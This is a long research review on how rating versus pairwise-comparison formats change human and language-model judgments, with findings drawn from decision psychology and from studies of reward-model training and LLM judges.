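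One of their problems concerned two highway safety programs. Program X saved more lives than program Y but cost more for each life saved. When people chose between them, 67% picked X. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programs equally attractive. X actually cost $55 million, so if someone filled in a lower cost for X, the researchers inferred that this person would choose Y. Only 4% of the inferred choices favored X.

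A small change in weights can be enough to change the winner. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, describe another example from the 1988 research, with two candidates for an engineering job. Candidate A scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, and candidate B scored 78 and 91. Most people chose A, but the numbers they filled in when matching usually implied that B was better. Write w for the weight on technical skill, so that a candidate's value is

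w × technical score + (1 − w) × human relations score

If option A leads option B by 8 points on one score and trails by 15 on the other, A has the higher weighted total when the first score's weight, w, is above about 0.65 and the second score's weight is 1 − w. Someone who uses a w of 0.7 when choosing and 0.6 when matching will therefore choose A but give B the higher value.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggest that choosing encourages a simpler kind of reasoning. People can pick whichever option is better on the most important feature, which is easy to justify and doesn't require working out how much of one feature makes up for a lack of the other. In a study of environmental values that Slovic reports, 41% of respondents chose better air quality over an upgraded computer but put a higher price on the computer. Slovic explains this by saying that there are nobler reasons for choosing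 clean air. Hsee and colleagues, discussing a similar result, suggest that people feel selfish when they directly choose their own benefit over everyone's air, but not when they name a price for clean air.

A rater who compares two AI answers may also look for the reason that is easiest to defend, such as a factual error in one of them. If so, comparisons would give accuracy more weight relative to style than ratings do. The difference may be smaller than the highway figures suggest, because ratings fall between the extremes. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) found that people favored the option with the better main feature most often when choosing or judging the strength of their preference, less often when using rating scales, and least often when matching or giving monetary values. By analogy, a scale that runs from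 "A much better" to "B much better" should produce results closer to a plain choice than to separate ratings, even though it looks like a rating scale.

### Diagnosing the cause of a reversal

A reversal between choices and prices could mean that people's choices are inconsistent with one another, or that the choices are consistent but disagree with the prices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, distinguished these explanations by asking people to choose between each bet and a sum of cash, as well as between the usual two bets.

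The researchers then looked at people who chose the safe bet over the long shot but priced the long shot above the cash amount and the safe bet below it. For example, if the cash amount was $4, someone might price the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3. The two extra choices show why these people's prices contradicted their choice between the bets.

| Long shot or cash? | Safe bet or cash? | Diagnosis |
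|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Cash | The choices go in a circle: safe bet over long shot, long shot over cash, cash over safe bet |
| Cash | Cash | The price of the long shot is too high to fit the choices |
| Long shot | Safe bet | The price of the safe bet is too low to fit the choices |
| Cash | Safe bet | Both prices fail to fit the choices |

Between 40% and 50% of responses were reversals, the usual rate. Only 10% of the reversals involved circular choices. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, and nearly two-thirds of all reversals came from pricing the long shot too high. "Too high" means only that the price doesn't fit the person's choices. As Slovic points out, it doesn't imply that the choices are the true preferences and the prices are wrong.

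This matters for reward models because the Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a single score. No set of scores can reproduce choices that go in a circle. But if most people's choices are orderly, and their prices are too, one set of scores can fit the choices and another the prices. A reward model trained on the choices and one trained on the prices would then each fit its own data well but disagree with the other.

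Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman explain the high prices by scale compatibility. They propose that a feature gains weight when it is on the same scale as the response, because people don't have to translate it and the question draws attention to it. Prices are in dollars, so the dollar amounts count for more in pricing.

Slovic reports several tests of the compatibility explanation. When researchers replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as a week's movie pass or a dinner for two, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%, so compatibility seems to explain a good part of the effect but not all of it. Reversals also appeared without gambling. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher immediate cash value on the later one. Another experiment recorded what people looked at on a computer screen. Those who produced reversals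 spent a larger share of their time looking at the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while the others showed little difference.

AI answers have no dollar amounts, but the wording of a rating scale could have a similar effect. If a scale's labels describe tone, tone may count for more in the ratings than in an open choice between the same answers.

### One option at a time or two together

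A developer who switches from separate ratings to pairwise comparisons changes both the kind of answer raters give, from a score to a choice, and whether they can see the alternative. Hsee and colleagues treat these as separate causes and focus on the second.

An early experiment varied both the number of options shown at once and the type of response. Participants read about a dispute with a neighbor and judged possible settlements. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbor $800, and another gave each $500. When participants saw the two together and chose the more acceptable one, 75% chose the unequal settlement. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher.

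Hsee then held the response constant. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), 112 students said what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the KY computer language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Among students who saw only one candidate, the average offer was $26,800 for the experienced one and $32,700 for the one with better grades. The small gap in the first group could have been chance, but the shift between viewing conditions was too large to be explained that way.

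Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Students knew what a good grade average was, but they had no idea whether 70 programs was a lot. A feature like that has little influence when people see one option and more when they see two. The hypothesis therefore predicts that when preferences reverse, the option that is better on the hard-to-judge feature will do better when the two are shown side by side.

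In another experiment, 202 participants said what they would pay for two CD players. Player J had less sound distortion, at 0.003% against 0.01%, but held only five discs, while player S held 20. Most people cannot tell whether 0.01% is good, so Hsee told some participants that distortion in players on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%, and the effect disappeared in that group.

| Information about distortion | How people saw the players | Player J | Player S |
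|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range on the market | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Range on the market | Alone | $222 | $177 |

With the range available, people valued player J more in both conditions. The features hadn't become more or less important, so the prominence effect cannot easily explain the change.

Such information also affects how far apart ratings are. In another study by Hsee and colleagues, 294 students each saw one college applicant's score on an unfamiliar exam and rated the applicant's potential from 0 to 10. Without guidance, the average rating was 5.1 for a score of 1,100 and 5.8 for a score of 1,400. When students knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. A person who rates AI answers on an unfamiliar subject may be in the same position as the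 students without guidance. If their ratings barely separate two answers, they may see little difference, or they may not know what a good answer looks like.

Raters can probably judge the tone and tidy formatting of an AI answer easily on its own, but they notice missing information more easily when they see another answer that includes it. If so, comparisons should give completeness more weight than separate ratings do. They could also favor longer answers, because an answer only looks short next to a longer one.

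The prominence effect and the evaluability hypothesis can predict opposite effects. A refusal is obvious even when the rater sees only one answer, so the evaluability hypothesis predicts that it will count for relatively less when the rater sees two answers side by side. But if helpfulness is the most important feature to the rater, the prominence effect predicts that the refusal will count for more in a choice. Neither theory can predict the effect of a new format without information about the features and how people judge them.

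Preferences can also reverse when only the type of response changes. In an experiment by Nowlis and Simonson, described by Hsee and colleagues, everyone saw the same products together. People who chose one tended to favor cheaper products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave, while people who rated how likely they were to buy each one favored more expensive brands, such as a $179 Panasonic. Showing two AI answers side by side and asking for a rating of each would therefore remove only one of the two differences between ratings and comparisons.

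Raters who score answers separately rarely judge each one entirely on its own. Hsee and colleagues point out that raters who work through several answers to one prompt may remember the earlier ones and compare them. The order in which they rate the answers can then change how much comparison affects the ratings.

Judging one option at a time sometimes produces clear mistakes. Hsee (1998) found that people judging a single set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. When people saw both sets, they valued the larger one more. This format effect counts as a bias because the larger set contains everything in the smaller one.

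But seeing options together can mislead people too. Hsee and Zhang (*Distinction Bias*, 2004) argue that people often choose between options side by side and then experience only the one they chose. A difference that looked important in the comparison may go unnoticed afterward. Chatbot users usually read one answer at a time, so raters who compare answers may see differences that users will never notice. This is a good reason to use separate ratings if the aim is to predict users' satisfaction. It is a weaker reason if the aim is to judge factual errors, which can harm users whether or not they notice them.

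### Scale habits, ties and forced ranks

Raters who agree about the answers can still score them differently, because people use different parts of a rating scale. Some stay near the top, some avoid the extremes and others use the whole range. Survey researchers call these habits response styles.

Suppose a lenient rater would give answers B and C a 7 and a 6, and a strict rater would give them a 5 and a 4. Both prefer B. But if the lenient rater sees only C and the strict rater sees only B, C will score higher, 6 to 5. Comparing ratings from the same person avoids this error, because a habit of rating everything two points higher cancels out. The habit does not cancel out when ratings bunch at the top of the scale. A rater who thinks both answers are excellent may give each a 7, which records a tie even if they prefer one.

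Response styles also distort the correlations between ratings. Suppose each rating is the sum of a person's opinion and a personal habit, and that the two are unrelated. For two qualities, 1 and 2,

covariance of the ratings = covariance of the opinions + variance of the habit

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The variance of the habit is added to the covariance of the opinions, and because a variance is never negative, the habit can raise the covariance of the ratings but never lower it. If the opinions each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.3, and the habit has a variance of 0.8, the ratings have a covariance of 0.5 and a correlation of about 0.28. The two qualities then appear to go together in the ratings, even though people's opinions of them are negatively correlated.

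Ranking removes the habit, since everyone has to use the same set of places, but it creates the opposite problem. One item can rise only if another falls. Because the ranks always add up to the same total, that total has a variance of zero. If k items all have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, the correlation must be

−1 / (k − 1)

Even if raters put the items in random order, the ranks of any two items would have a correlation of −0.33 when there are four items and −0.08 when there are 13. A negative correlation between ranks therefore doesn't prove that people see two qualities as opposites. A rater who places one answer too high by mistake also pushes at least one other answer too low, so the six pairs from a ranking of four answers are not six independent judgments.

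A common correction for lenient and strict raters is to subtract each person's average from their ratings. Each person's corrected ratings then always add up to zero, so they have a fixed total, as ranks do. They also no longer show whether the rater thought all the answers were good or all were poor.

### Ratings and rankings in the 1980 General Social Survey

Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared the two formats using a randomized experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. The experiment was about the qualities people want in children. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a longer account of the experiment, gives results for parents.

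In *The Measurement of Values for Children*, 655 parents ranked 13 qualities. They picked the three most desirable and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. The other seven tied in the middle. A separate group of 318 parents rated each quality on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important". The table shows six of the 13 qualities.

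| Quality | Ranked in the top three | Rated "extremely important" |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 66% | 66% |
| Good sense | 41% | 40% |
| Responsibility | 34% | 38% |
| Obedience | 32% | 45% |
| Being neat and clean | 6% | 25% |
| Acting as a child should | 3% | 25% |

The two groups put the 13 qualities in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.966. In both formats, honesty ranked highest and the lowest-ranked quality was acting as a child should. But the ratings were bunched near the top of the scale. On average, parents called between four and five of the 13 qualities "extremely important", and even the lowest-rated quality had an average between "fairly" and "very" important.

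The differences between individual parents were much less similar across rankings and ratings. The researchers used factor analysis to look for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between many answers. The rankings fitted a single line with self-direction at one end and conformity at the other. Parents who ranked good sense and curiosity high tended to rank obedience and manners low. The ratings produced two separate traits, self-direction and conformity, with a correlation of 0.68, so parents who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too.

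The format could partly explain both patterns. Ranking forces some opposition between the qualities, and response styles push the ratings together. The researchers used a model that accounted for the fixed total in the rankings, and they took a weighted difference between the two traits to remove the general tendency to rate high or low. They then used education, occupation, income, race and religion to predict each parent's position between self-direction and conformity. These characteristics explained 44% of the variation in the rankings and 27% in the ratings.

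The researchers took this as evidence for ranking, but the test may have favored it. They chose characteristics that earlier studies had linked to parents' values, and those studies had used rankings. They also reported that the ranking model did not fit the data very well. The result is stronger evidence that the formats disagree about individuals than that ranking is right.

A similar average order of AI answers is therefore limited reassurance. Ratings and rankings might give a developer the same result about which of several very different answers most people prefer, but still reveal different groups of raters with distinct tastes.

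### Whether ratings or rankings are more valid

In *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis*, Krosnick and Alwin (1988) investigated why ratings and rankings had produced different correlations. They suspected the cause was raters who avoid hard choices by giving every quality the same high rating. Using data from 466 adults in the 1980 survey, they removed the people who did not differentiate between the qualities. The ratings then gave results similar to those from rankings.

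An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 30 people rate obedience 4 and curiosity 2, and another 30 do the reverse. The correlation between the two ratings is −1. If 40 more people give both a 5, the correlation becomes +0.23, even though the first 60 haven't changed their opinions.

Krosnick and Alwin concluded that ranking may be the better way to measure values because it makes people differentiate between qualities. That conclusion depends on why some people did not differentiate when rating. If they were avoiding effort, ranking may get a more considered answer from them, but if they valued the qualities equally, it would force them to invent differences. Removing these people makes the two formats agree in either case, so the agreement cannot show which explanation is right.

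In *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) argued that ratings are more valid than rankings. They had the same people both rank and rate 42 values, then compared how well each format predicted other things it should be related to (predictive validity). Using the same people avoids one weakness of the 1980 experiment, in which different people used each format. The comparison also directly tests the assumption behind ranking, since sharper distinctions should improve prediction only if they are real.

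Ratings could plausibly have an advantage over rankings because a strict ranking of 42 values settles the order of 861 pairs, and few people can have a considered opinion on all of them. Ratings let people leave close pairs tied and show how much they care about each value. Ranking also takes three times as long as a similar rating task, according to an estimate cited in *The Measurement of Values for Children*. The paper cites an earlier study in which ratings predicted other measures somewhat better, and evidence that rankings are slightly more stable over time, so a more reliable format is not necessarily more valid.

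Alwin and Krosnick tested how well people's backgrounds predicted their values, while Maio and colleagues tested how well the values predicted other responses. The studies also used different numbers of items, and sorting 13 qualities into five groups is much easier than sorting 42 values. Neither result shows that one format is generally more valid. What the developer wants to predict probably matters more. A relative measure is suited to predicting which answer a person will pick, and an absolute one to predicting whether they will be satisfied with it.

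### Revealed or constructed preferences

The argument over validity assumes that people already have preferences that a format can measure. Slovic doubts this for many decisions. He quotes Tversky and Richard Thaler, who compare views about preferences to three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Similarly, people might report existing preferences with some distortion, know their preferences directly, or construct them when asked.

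One reason to think people have existing preferences is that much of what they report stays the same when the format changes. The parents in the 1980 survey put the qualities in almost the same order whether they ranked or rated them. Telling people the range of distortion in CD players removed a reversal, as expected if they had always cared about sound quality but could not judge the distortion figure. If preferences exist, some formats should capture them better than others. Krosnick writes that an older view among survey researchers, that different question forms may give different results but are all equally informative, now faces challenges from many directions. Researchers can test which format is more valid by comparing the answers from each with behavior or other outside evidence.

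The case for construction is that this outside evidence can be hard to find. When a person's choice and price disagree, nothing in the two answers shows which is the real preference. The markets that eliminated reversals don't settle the matter either, because feedback and penalties may have helped people discover what they wanted or may simply have taught them to answer consistently. Slovic argues that people construct preferences when the options are complex and unfamiliar. They start from a convenient number and adjust it, rely on the most important feature, or ignore the features the options share, and the format affects which method they use.

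Slovic's account applies better to some judgments of AI answers than to others. Raters don't construct their answer to a factual question, such as who South Africa's president is, but they may well construct an opinion about how much to value a reminder to check recent sources, since few people have had reason to think about that before.

If raters already have a preference, a developer can treat a format effect as a measurement error and try to correct it, but if they construct one as they answer, there may be no earlier preference to correct toward. Slovic cites a proposal that designers of environmental value surveys should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". These designers would break a difficult judgment into parts, help people weigh them, and defend the result by the quality of that process. A developer who took this approach to AI answers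 would have to decide whether raters see alternatives, which qualities they consider and how much time they get, and then justify those conditions as a good way to form a judgment.

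## Ratings against comparisons in judgments of AI answers

Decision research gives good reason to expect that people will order some AI answers differently when rating them than when comparing them. It is a poor guide to how often this happens, because it studied items such as gambles and CD players, which are not much like a page of text. The first direct test on AI answers appeared in 2023. Later papers still cite its main result, that ratings and comparisons disagree on about 60% of pairs. Most of that disagreement comes from ties, and the study could not determine how much of the rest was noise.

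### The first direct test

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model that is now outdated, write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. In one format, raters scored a single answer from 1 to 7. In the other, they saw two answers to the same instruction and picked the better one or called them equal. The guidelines for both formats mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and left room for the rater's own judgment. The researchers then turned the ratings into preferences by checking which answer in a pair had the higher rating.

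Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 500 pairs in both formats, with four people for each judgment, producing 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the early ChatGPT, judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats. Ratings and comparisons were inconsistent for 59.4% of the pairs judged by people and 58% of those judged by GPT-3.5 (the paper's introduction swaps these figures). In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons were inconsistent for 50% of pairs.

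The researchers also asked some raters to explain their judgments. The paper's abstract concludes that people rate dense answers higher but prefer accuracy when comparing, although the paper's leading example shows the opposite. The instruction was to write a question of 15 to 30 words that included a blank and the word "peeling", and both answers failed to follow it fully. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the longer one, and one of them called the shorter one "kind of boring in comparison". The people who gave ratings checked each requirement in turn. They gave the longer answer 2, 1 and 2 because it broke nearly all of them, and gave the shorter one 4, 4 and 5.

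In this example, mistakes hurt an answer more in the ratings than in the comparisons. The prominence effect would suggest the opposite if following the instructions is the most important feature. One example can't settle the matter, but it is a reason not to assume that comparisons always favor accuracy.

### Ties and reversals in the human judgments

The results for the 500 human pairs show what kind of disagreement makes up the 59.4%.

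| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer | Comparison: second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| Ratings: first answer | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Ratings: second answer | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Total | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | |

The two formats gave the same result on 40.6% of pairs (13.3 + 13.1 + 14.2). On another 45.0% (12.4 + 15.1 + 8.2 + 9.3), one format recorded a tie and the other a winner. The formats picked opposite winners on only 14.2% (7.8 + 6.4). For a developer, these reversals are much more serious than a tie in one format, because they put opposite labels into the training data, while a tie usually just means one fewer pair.

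The reversal rate looks higher if ties are left out. Both formats named a winner on 41.5% of pairs, and 34% of those (roughly 71 of 208) were reversals. Given that sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 41%.

Chance alone would produce some agreement. If the two formats had nothing to do with each other but kept the same totals, they would agree on

0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 ≈ 0.33

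of pairs. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.406 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.11, which is very low. The main reason is that the formats did not agree on which pairs were close. Among pairs that tied in the ratings, 33% also tied in the comparison. Among pairs with a winner in the ratings, 30% tied in the comparison, so a tie in one format said almost nothing about a tie in the other. On the pairs that both formats decided, kappa rises to about 0.32.

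The number of ties also depends on how the researchers combined the ratings. Each result in the table pools the judgments of three people. Elsewhere in the paper, Bansal and colleagues average three ratings and round to the nearest whole number. If they did the same here, which seems likely, an answer rated 5, 5 and 6 would tie with one rated 4, 5 and 5, because both averages round to 5. Without the rounding, the first answer would win. A finer scale or a different rule for combining ratings could therefore change the 60% a good deal, even if people's opinions of the answers stayed the same.

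GPT-3.5 produced even more ties and fewer reversals.

| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Reversal | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Reversals among pairs decided in both | 34% | 38% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The researchers told GPT-3.5 to name one of the two answers in each pair. They asked about each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. The 47.1% of pairs recorded as ties are therefore pairs on which GPT-3.5 contradicted itself when only the order changed, not pairs it judged equal. Since the comparisons were this unstable, their disagreement with the ratings on 58% of pairs is not very surprising.

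### Noise, different raters or the format

The human disagreement can't yet be called a format effect, for two reasons. The first is that the two formats had different raters. According to an appendix, 26 people took part, 13 for each format, so any lasting differences in taste or strictness between the groups can't be separated from the effect of format. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), however, describes the same study as having used the same annotators for both.

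The second reason is that nobody judged the same item twice in the same format, so there is no baseline for how often raters disagree with themselves. Bansal and colleagues checked whether the result depended on which three of the four raters they pooled, and found a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. The 59.4% is therefore stable for this set of raters, but that doesn't explain where the disagreement comes from, since four noisy raters could also produce a stable rate of disagreement.

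The paper contains a rough substitute for the missing baseline. To measure agreement within the comparison format, the researchers checked a fourth person's choice against the pooled choice of the other three. They gave full credit for a match and half credit if only one side had called a tie, and the score was 62.7%. Applying the same scoring across the two formats gives 40.6 + 45.0 / 2, or 63.1%. By this measure, ratings agreed with comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons agreed with those of three others.

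A format effect is still possible. One person's choice is noisier than a pooled choice, so two pooled sets of comparisons would probably have agreed more than 62.7% of the time. Together, the changes in format and raters could have reduced agreement by at most the difference between that unknown figure and 63.1%.

Noise could explain nearly all of the observed 34% rate of opposite winners or only about two-thirds of it, depending on how many of the pairs were close. Suppose that the format has no effect and that any two raters agree on 65% of the pairs they both decide, which is within the usual range for AI answers. If every pair is equally hard, each rater picks the better answer 77% of the time, a majority of three picks it 87% of the time, and two such majorities name opposite winners on 23% of pairs. If instead all raters agree on 30% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, two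 raters still agree 65% of the time, but pooling their judgments doesn't help, and the majorities name opposite winners on 35% of pairs.

Many of the pairs on which the formats disagreed were probably close. When the formats picked opposite winners, the two answers' ratings differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 points when they picked the same winner. The four people making comparisons were also more divided on the pairs where the formats disagreed. Bansal and colleagues suggest that when two answers are close, people judge them on particular qualities, and that the format affects which ones. Noise would produce the same patterns, as the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest. The "slightly better" choices there changed so often that the researchers left them out when they tested models.

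Another experiment comes close to separating the causes. Bansal and colleagues collected a third set of judgments, in which raters saw both answers together but still rated each from 1 to 7. The order implied by these ratings disagreed with the order from the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. They conclude that raters attend to different qualities when they see both answers, which is roughly what evaluability would predict. However, separate ratings and direct comparisons disagree at almost exactly the same rate. Either seeing the answers together accounts for nearly the whole effect, or any new set of judgments on these pairs would disagree with the first about 58% of the time. Collecting the separate ratings twice would have shown which explanation was right, and would have taken little work for 500 pairs.

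### Reward models trained on each format

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the format matters after training. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, because there were too few human judgments to train on. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Raters then judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

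When people made these judgments by comparison, Alpaca-7B's ordinary answers won 33.9% of the time. Answers picked by the ratings-trained reward model won 39.2%, and those picked by the comparison-trained model won 45.1%. When people gave ratings instead, the ratings-trained model was slightly ahead, gaining 5.0 points over the ordinary answers while the comparison-trained model gained 4.3. Each evaluation format favored the reward model trained on the same format, which the paper calls evaluation inconsistency.

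This is potentially better evidence for a format effect than the 60% figure, because noise can't easily produce it. If ratings and comparisons reflected the same preferences with different random errors, one reward model might be better than the other, but it should be better on average in both kinds of evaluation. Extra noise in the evaluation can shrink its lead but shouldn't reverse it.

The human results don't clearly show a reversal, though. With 553 instructions, a win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the 0.7-point lead in the ratings could easily be chance. The comparison-trained model did better when people compared answers, and the two models were level when people rated them.

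The pattern is clearer when GPT-3.5 does the evaluating. In one version of the experiment, the researchers based the reward models on a smaller language model, RoBERTa-Large, instead. The training method might have caused the difference between the two reward models, because the one trained on ratings used squared error and the one trained on comparisons used the Bradley-Terry loss. To check, the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and trained a third reward model on them with the Bradley-Terry loss.

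| Reward model trained on | Win rate when GPT-3.5 gave ratings | Win rate when GPT-3.5 compared |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, as scores | 47.7% | 43.9% |
| Ratings converted into pairs | 46% | 45% |
| Comparisons | 42.0% | 47.3% |

With the same loss for both, the ratings still did better in one evaluation, by 4.0 points instead of 5.7, and the comparisons did better in the other, by 2.3 points instead of 3.4. The training method may therefore account for some of the difference. The conversion also discarded 57% of the pairs as ties, which makes the test less exact. In another variant, the researchers trained Alpaca-7B further on the chosen answers, and each lead was only about one point.

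In these versions, GPT-3.5 both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the findings show a systematic difference between how GPT-3.5 rates answers and how it compares them. An experiment with human labels would be needed to test whether people show a similar difference and whether a reward model would learn it from them.

### Planted features and language-model judges

Even proof that format affects judgments would not show which format produces better ones. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, approached this by having a language model rewrite answers in ways that should not affect how they are judged. The rewrites sounded more assertive, more wordy and complex, or more flattering, but kept the facts the same, including any mistakes. The only judges were four open language models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

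In the main experiment, each judge evaluated pairs of answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions. The researchers then rewrote the losing answer and asked the judge again. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers and in about 9% when it scored them separately. These rates were nearly the same for all three features (35 to 36% when comparing and 9 to 10% when scoring), and larger judges did no better than small ones.

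Random noise is an unlikely explanation. The researchers read the verdicts from the probabilities the judge assigned to each possible response and combined both orders of every pair, so asking again without a rewrite should have given nearly the same result. General sensitivity to wording is harder to rule out. A neutral rewrite, with new wording but the same tone, would have shown how many verdicts flip when only the wording changes.

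The flips also may not all have been errors. MT-Bench questions are open-ended, and the instruction for the flattering rewrite asked for answers that were "exceptionally polite" and supportive, which some users might prefer. In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues wrote 400 prompts with three formatting instructions each, such as a number of paragraphs or a required keyword, and used a program to check whether answers obeyed them. The judges had to assess only whether the answers followed these instructions. When two answers obeyed all three and differed only in style, the judges gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time. When comparing them, the same judges called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although ties were allowed.

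This may explain the 35%, since a judge that is reluctant to call a tie has to choose on some basis, and if two answers are equally good, only style is left to choose on. The 9% was not merely a result of insensitive scores. A seven-point scale is coarse, and a judge that gives most answers the same score won't easily change its verdict, whether the change to an answer is irrelevant or important. The researchers tested for this by making an answer that broke one, two or three instructions sound more assertive. Without the assertive tone, both formats generally identified the better answer. With it, comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the answer broke only one or two instructions, while scores stayed about as accurate as before.

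Comparisons had other weaknesses in these tests. On a different dataset, a Llama judge's choices were circular (it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A) in 8% to 11% of cases, depending on the model's size. When the judge ranked three answers, replacing one with a different answer reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases.

The advantage of scoring doesn't hold for every task, even for language models. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, mark the errors in translations either singly or side by side. All three ranked the translations better for accuracy and fluency when they judged them side by side. For Gemini 3 Flash, the ranking score for accuracy rose from 59.3 to 67.0. The order of the two translations made no significant difference, though it did for older judges such as GPT-3.5. Part of the gain may come from using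 human judgments as the standard, since human experts usually see several translations of the same sentence when they judge them.

The two studies are compatible, because comparisons may be more accurate on ordinary pairs and still be easier to sway with a planted feature. That susceptibility matters a lot for a reward model, since training amplifies small quirks in the judgments.

People might be swayed less than these judges, or more. Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that assertiveness influences human raters too, but that evidence doesn't show whether the influence depends on the format. To find out, a researcher could randomly assign people to score or compare answers to prompts whose answers a program can check, with the planted feature in some answers and a neutral rewrite in others. Both groups would need a way to record a tie. They would also need to judge some unchanged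 items twice, because people, unlike these judges, can't be assumed to give the same judgment each time. No one should see an answer next to its own rewrite, because a person who sees the same facts in two different tones will probably guess what the study is about.

### Experiments with human raters since 2025

Several newer studies vary the format that human raters use. Two of them have the same raters use every format, which fixes the main weakness of the 2023 study, but neither looks at chatbot answers.

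In Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, professional translators judged machine translations from Chinese to English and from English to German. The same three translators judged each translation in three formats. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or rated which of two side-by-side translations was better on a five-point scale, without marking errors. The first two formats differ only in whether the translator sees one translation or two, and the second and third differ only in the task.

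Formats that differed only in what the translators saw agreed on 63.5% of pairs; those that differed only in what the translators did agreed on 62.8%; and those that differed in both agreed on 55.4%. The two changes seem to matter about equally and their effects seem to add up, as one would expect if viewing and responding were separate causes. But Song and colleagues note that the translators marked single translations in 2023 and did the other two tasks in 2024, so two of the three agreement rates reflect a year's gap as well as a change of format. The study also has no repeats within a format, so it can't show how far below 100% agreement would have been without a change of format. It may have been far below, since different translators using the same format agreed only modestly, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.22 to 0.36.

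The study gives some direct evidence that seeing two translations together changes how translators mark errors. When two translations from Chinese contained the same error, translators marked it the same way in both only 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately, and 67% of the time if they saw them together. For translations into German, the rate rose from 45% to 79%. Some of the disagreement between separate scores and comparisons must therefore come from people missing an error in one text that they noticed in the other.

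Translators tied 7% of pairs when marking errors one translation at a time, and 16% to 19% when choosing between two. In the 2023 study, by contrast, ratings tied more often than comparisons. The studies probably differ because error scores add up many small penalties and are seldom exactly equal, while ratings on a seven-point scale often are. How often ratings tie depends mostly on how fine the scale is, and so does any disagreement rate that counts ties.

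Zhao and colleagues had 15 experts each judge 50 Chinese paintings on five qualities, first by rating them from 1 to 5 and then, after two days' rest, by comparing pairs. The researchers converted the ratings into pairs so that both formats had the same three outcomes. Experts agreed with each other more when comparing than when rating. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.37 against 0.31, and all five experts on a panel agreed on 42% of pairs against 29%.

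The researchers acknowledge that the comparisons may have benefited from coming later, when the experts already knew the paintings. The comparisons also took about 108 hours in total, against 7 for the ratings.

Unusually, this study had each expert judge 30 pairs a second time, at least ten pairs later. They gave the same answer between 78% and 93% of the time. The interval was short enough for some experts to remember their first answer, so the true rates may be lower. Still, the same experts judged the same items in both formats, and the repeats provide a baseline for the comparisons. The published analysis concentrates on how well the experts agreed with each other. For this report, it would be more useful to know how often an expert's ratings contradicted their own comparisons. Anyone could calculate this from the raw judgments, which the researchers plan to release.

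*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar different language models' answers are, collected 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons of answers to the same 50 open-ended prompts, with 25 people judging each item. Averaging that many judgments removes most of the noise. If the same two answers were both rated and compared, and the average rating favored one while the average comparison favored the other, the reversal would be hard to attribute to noise. It would show how the format changes the average opinion, but not how it changes any one person's.

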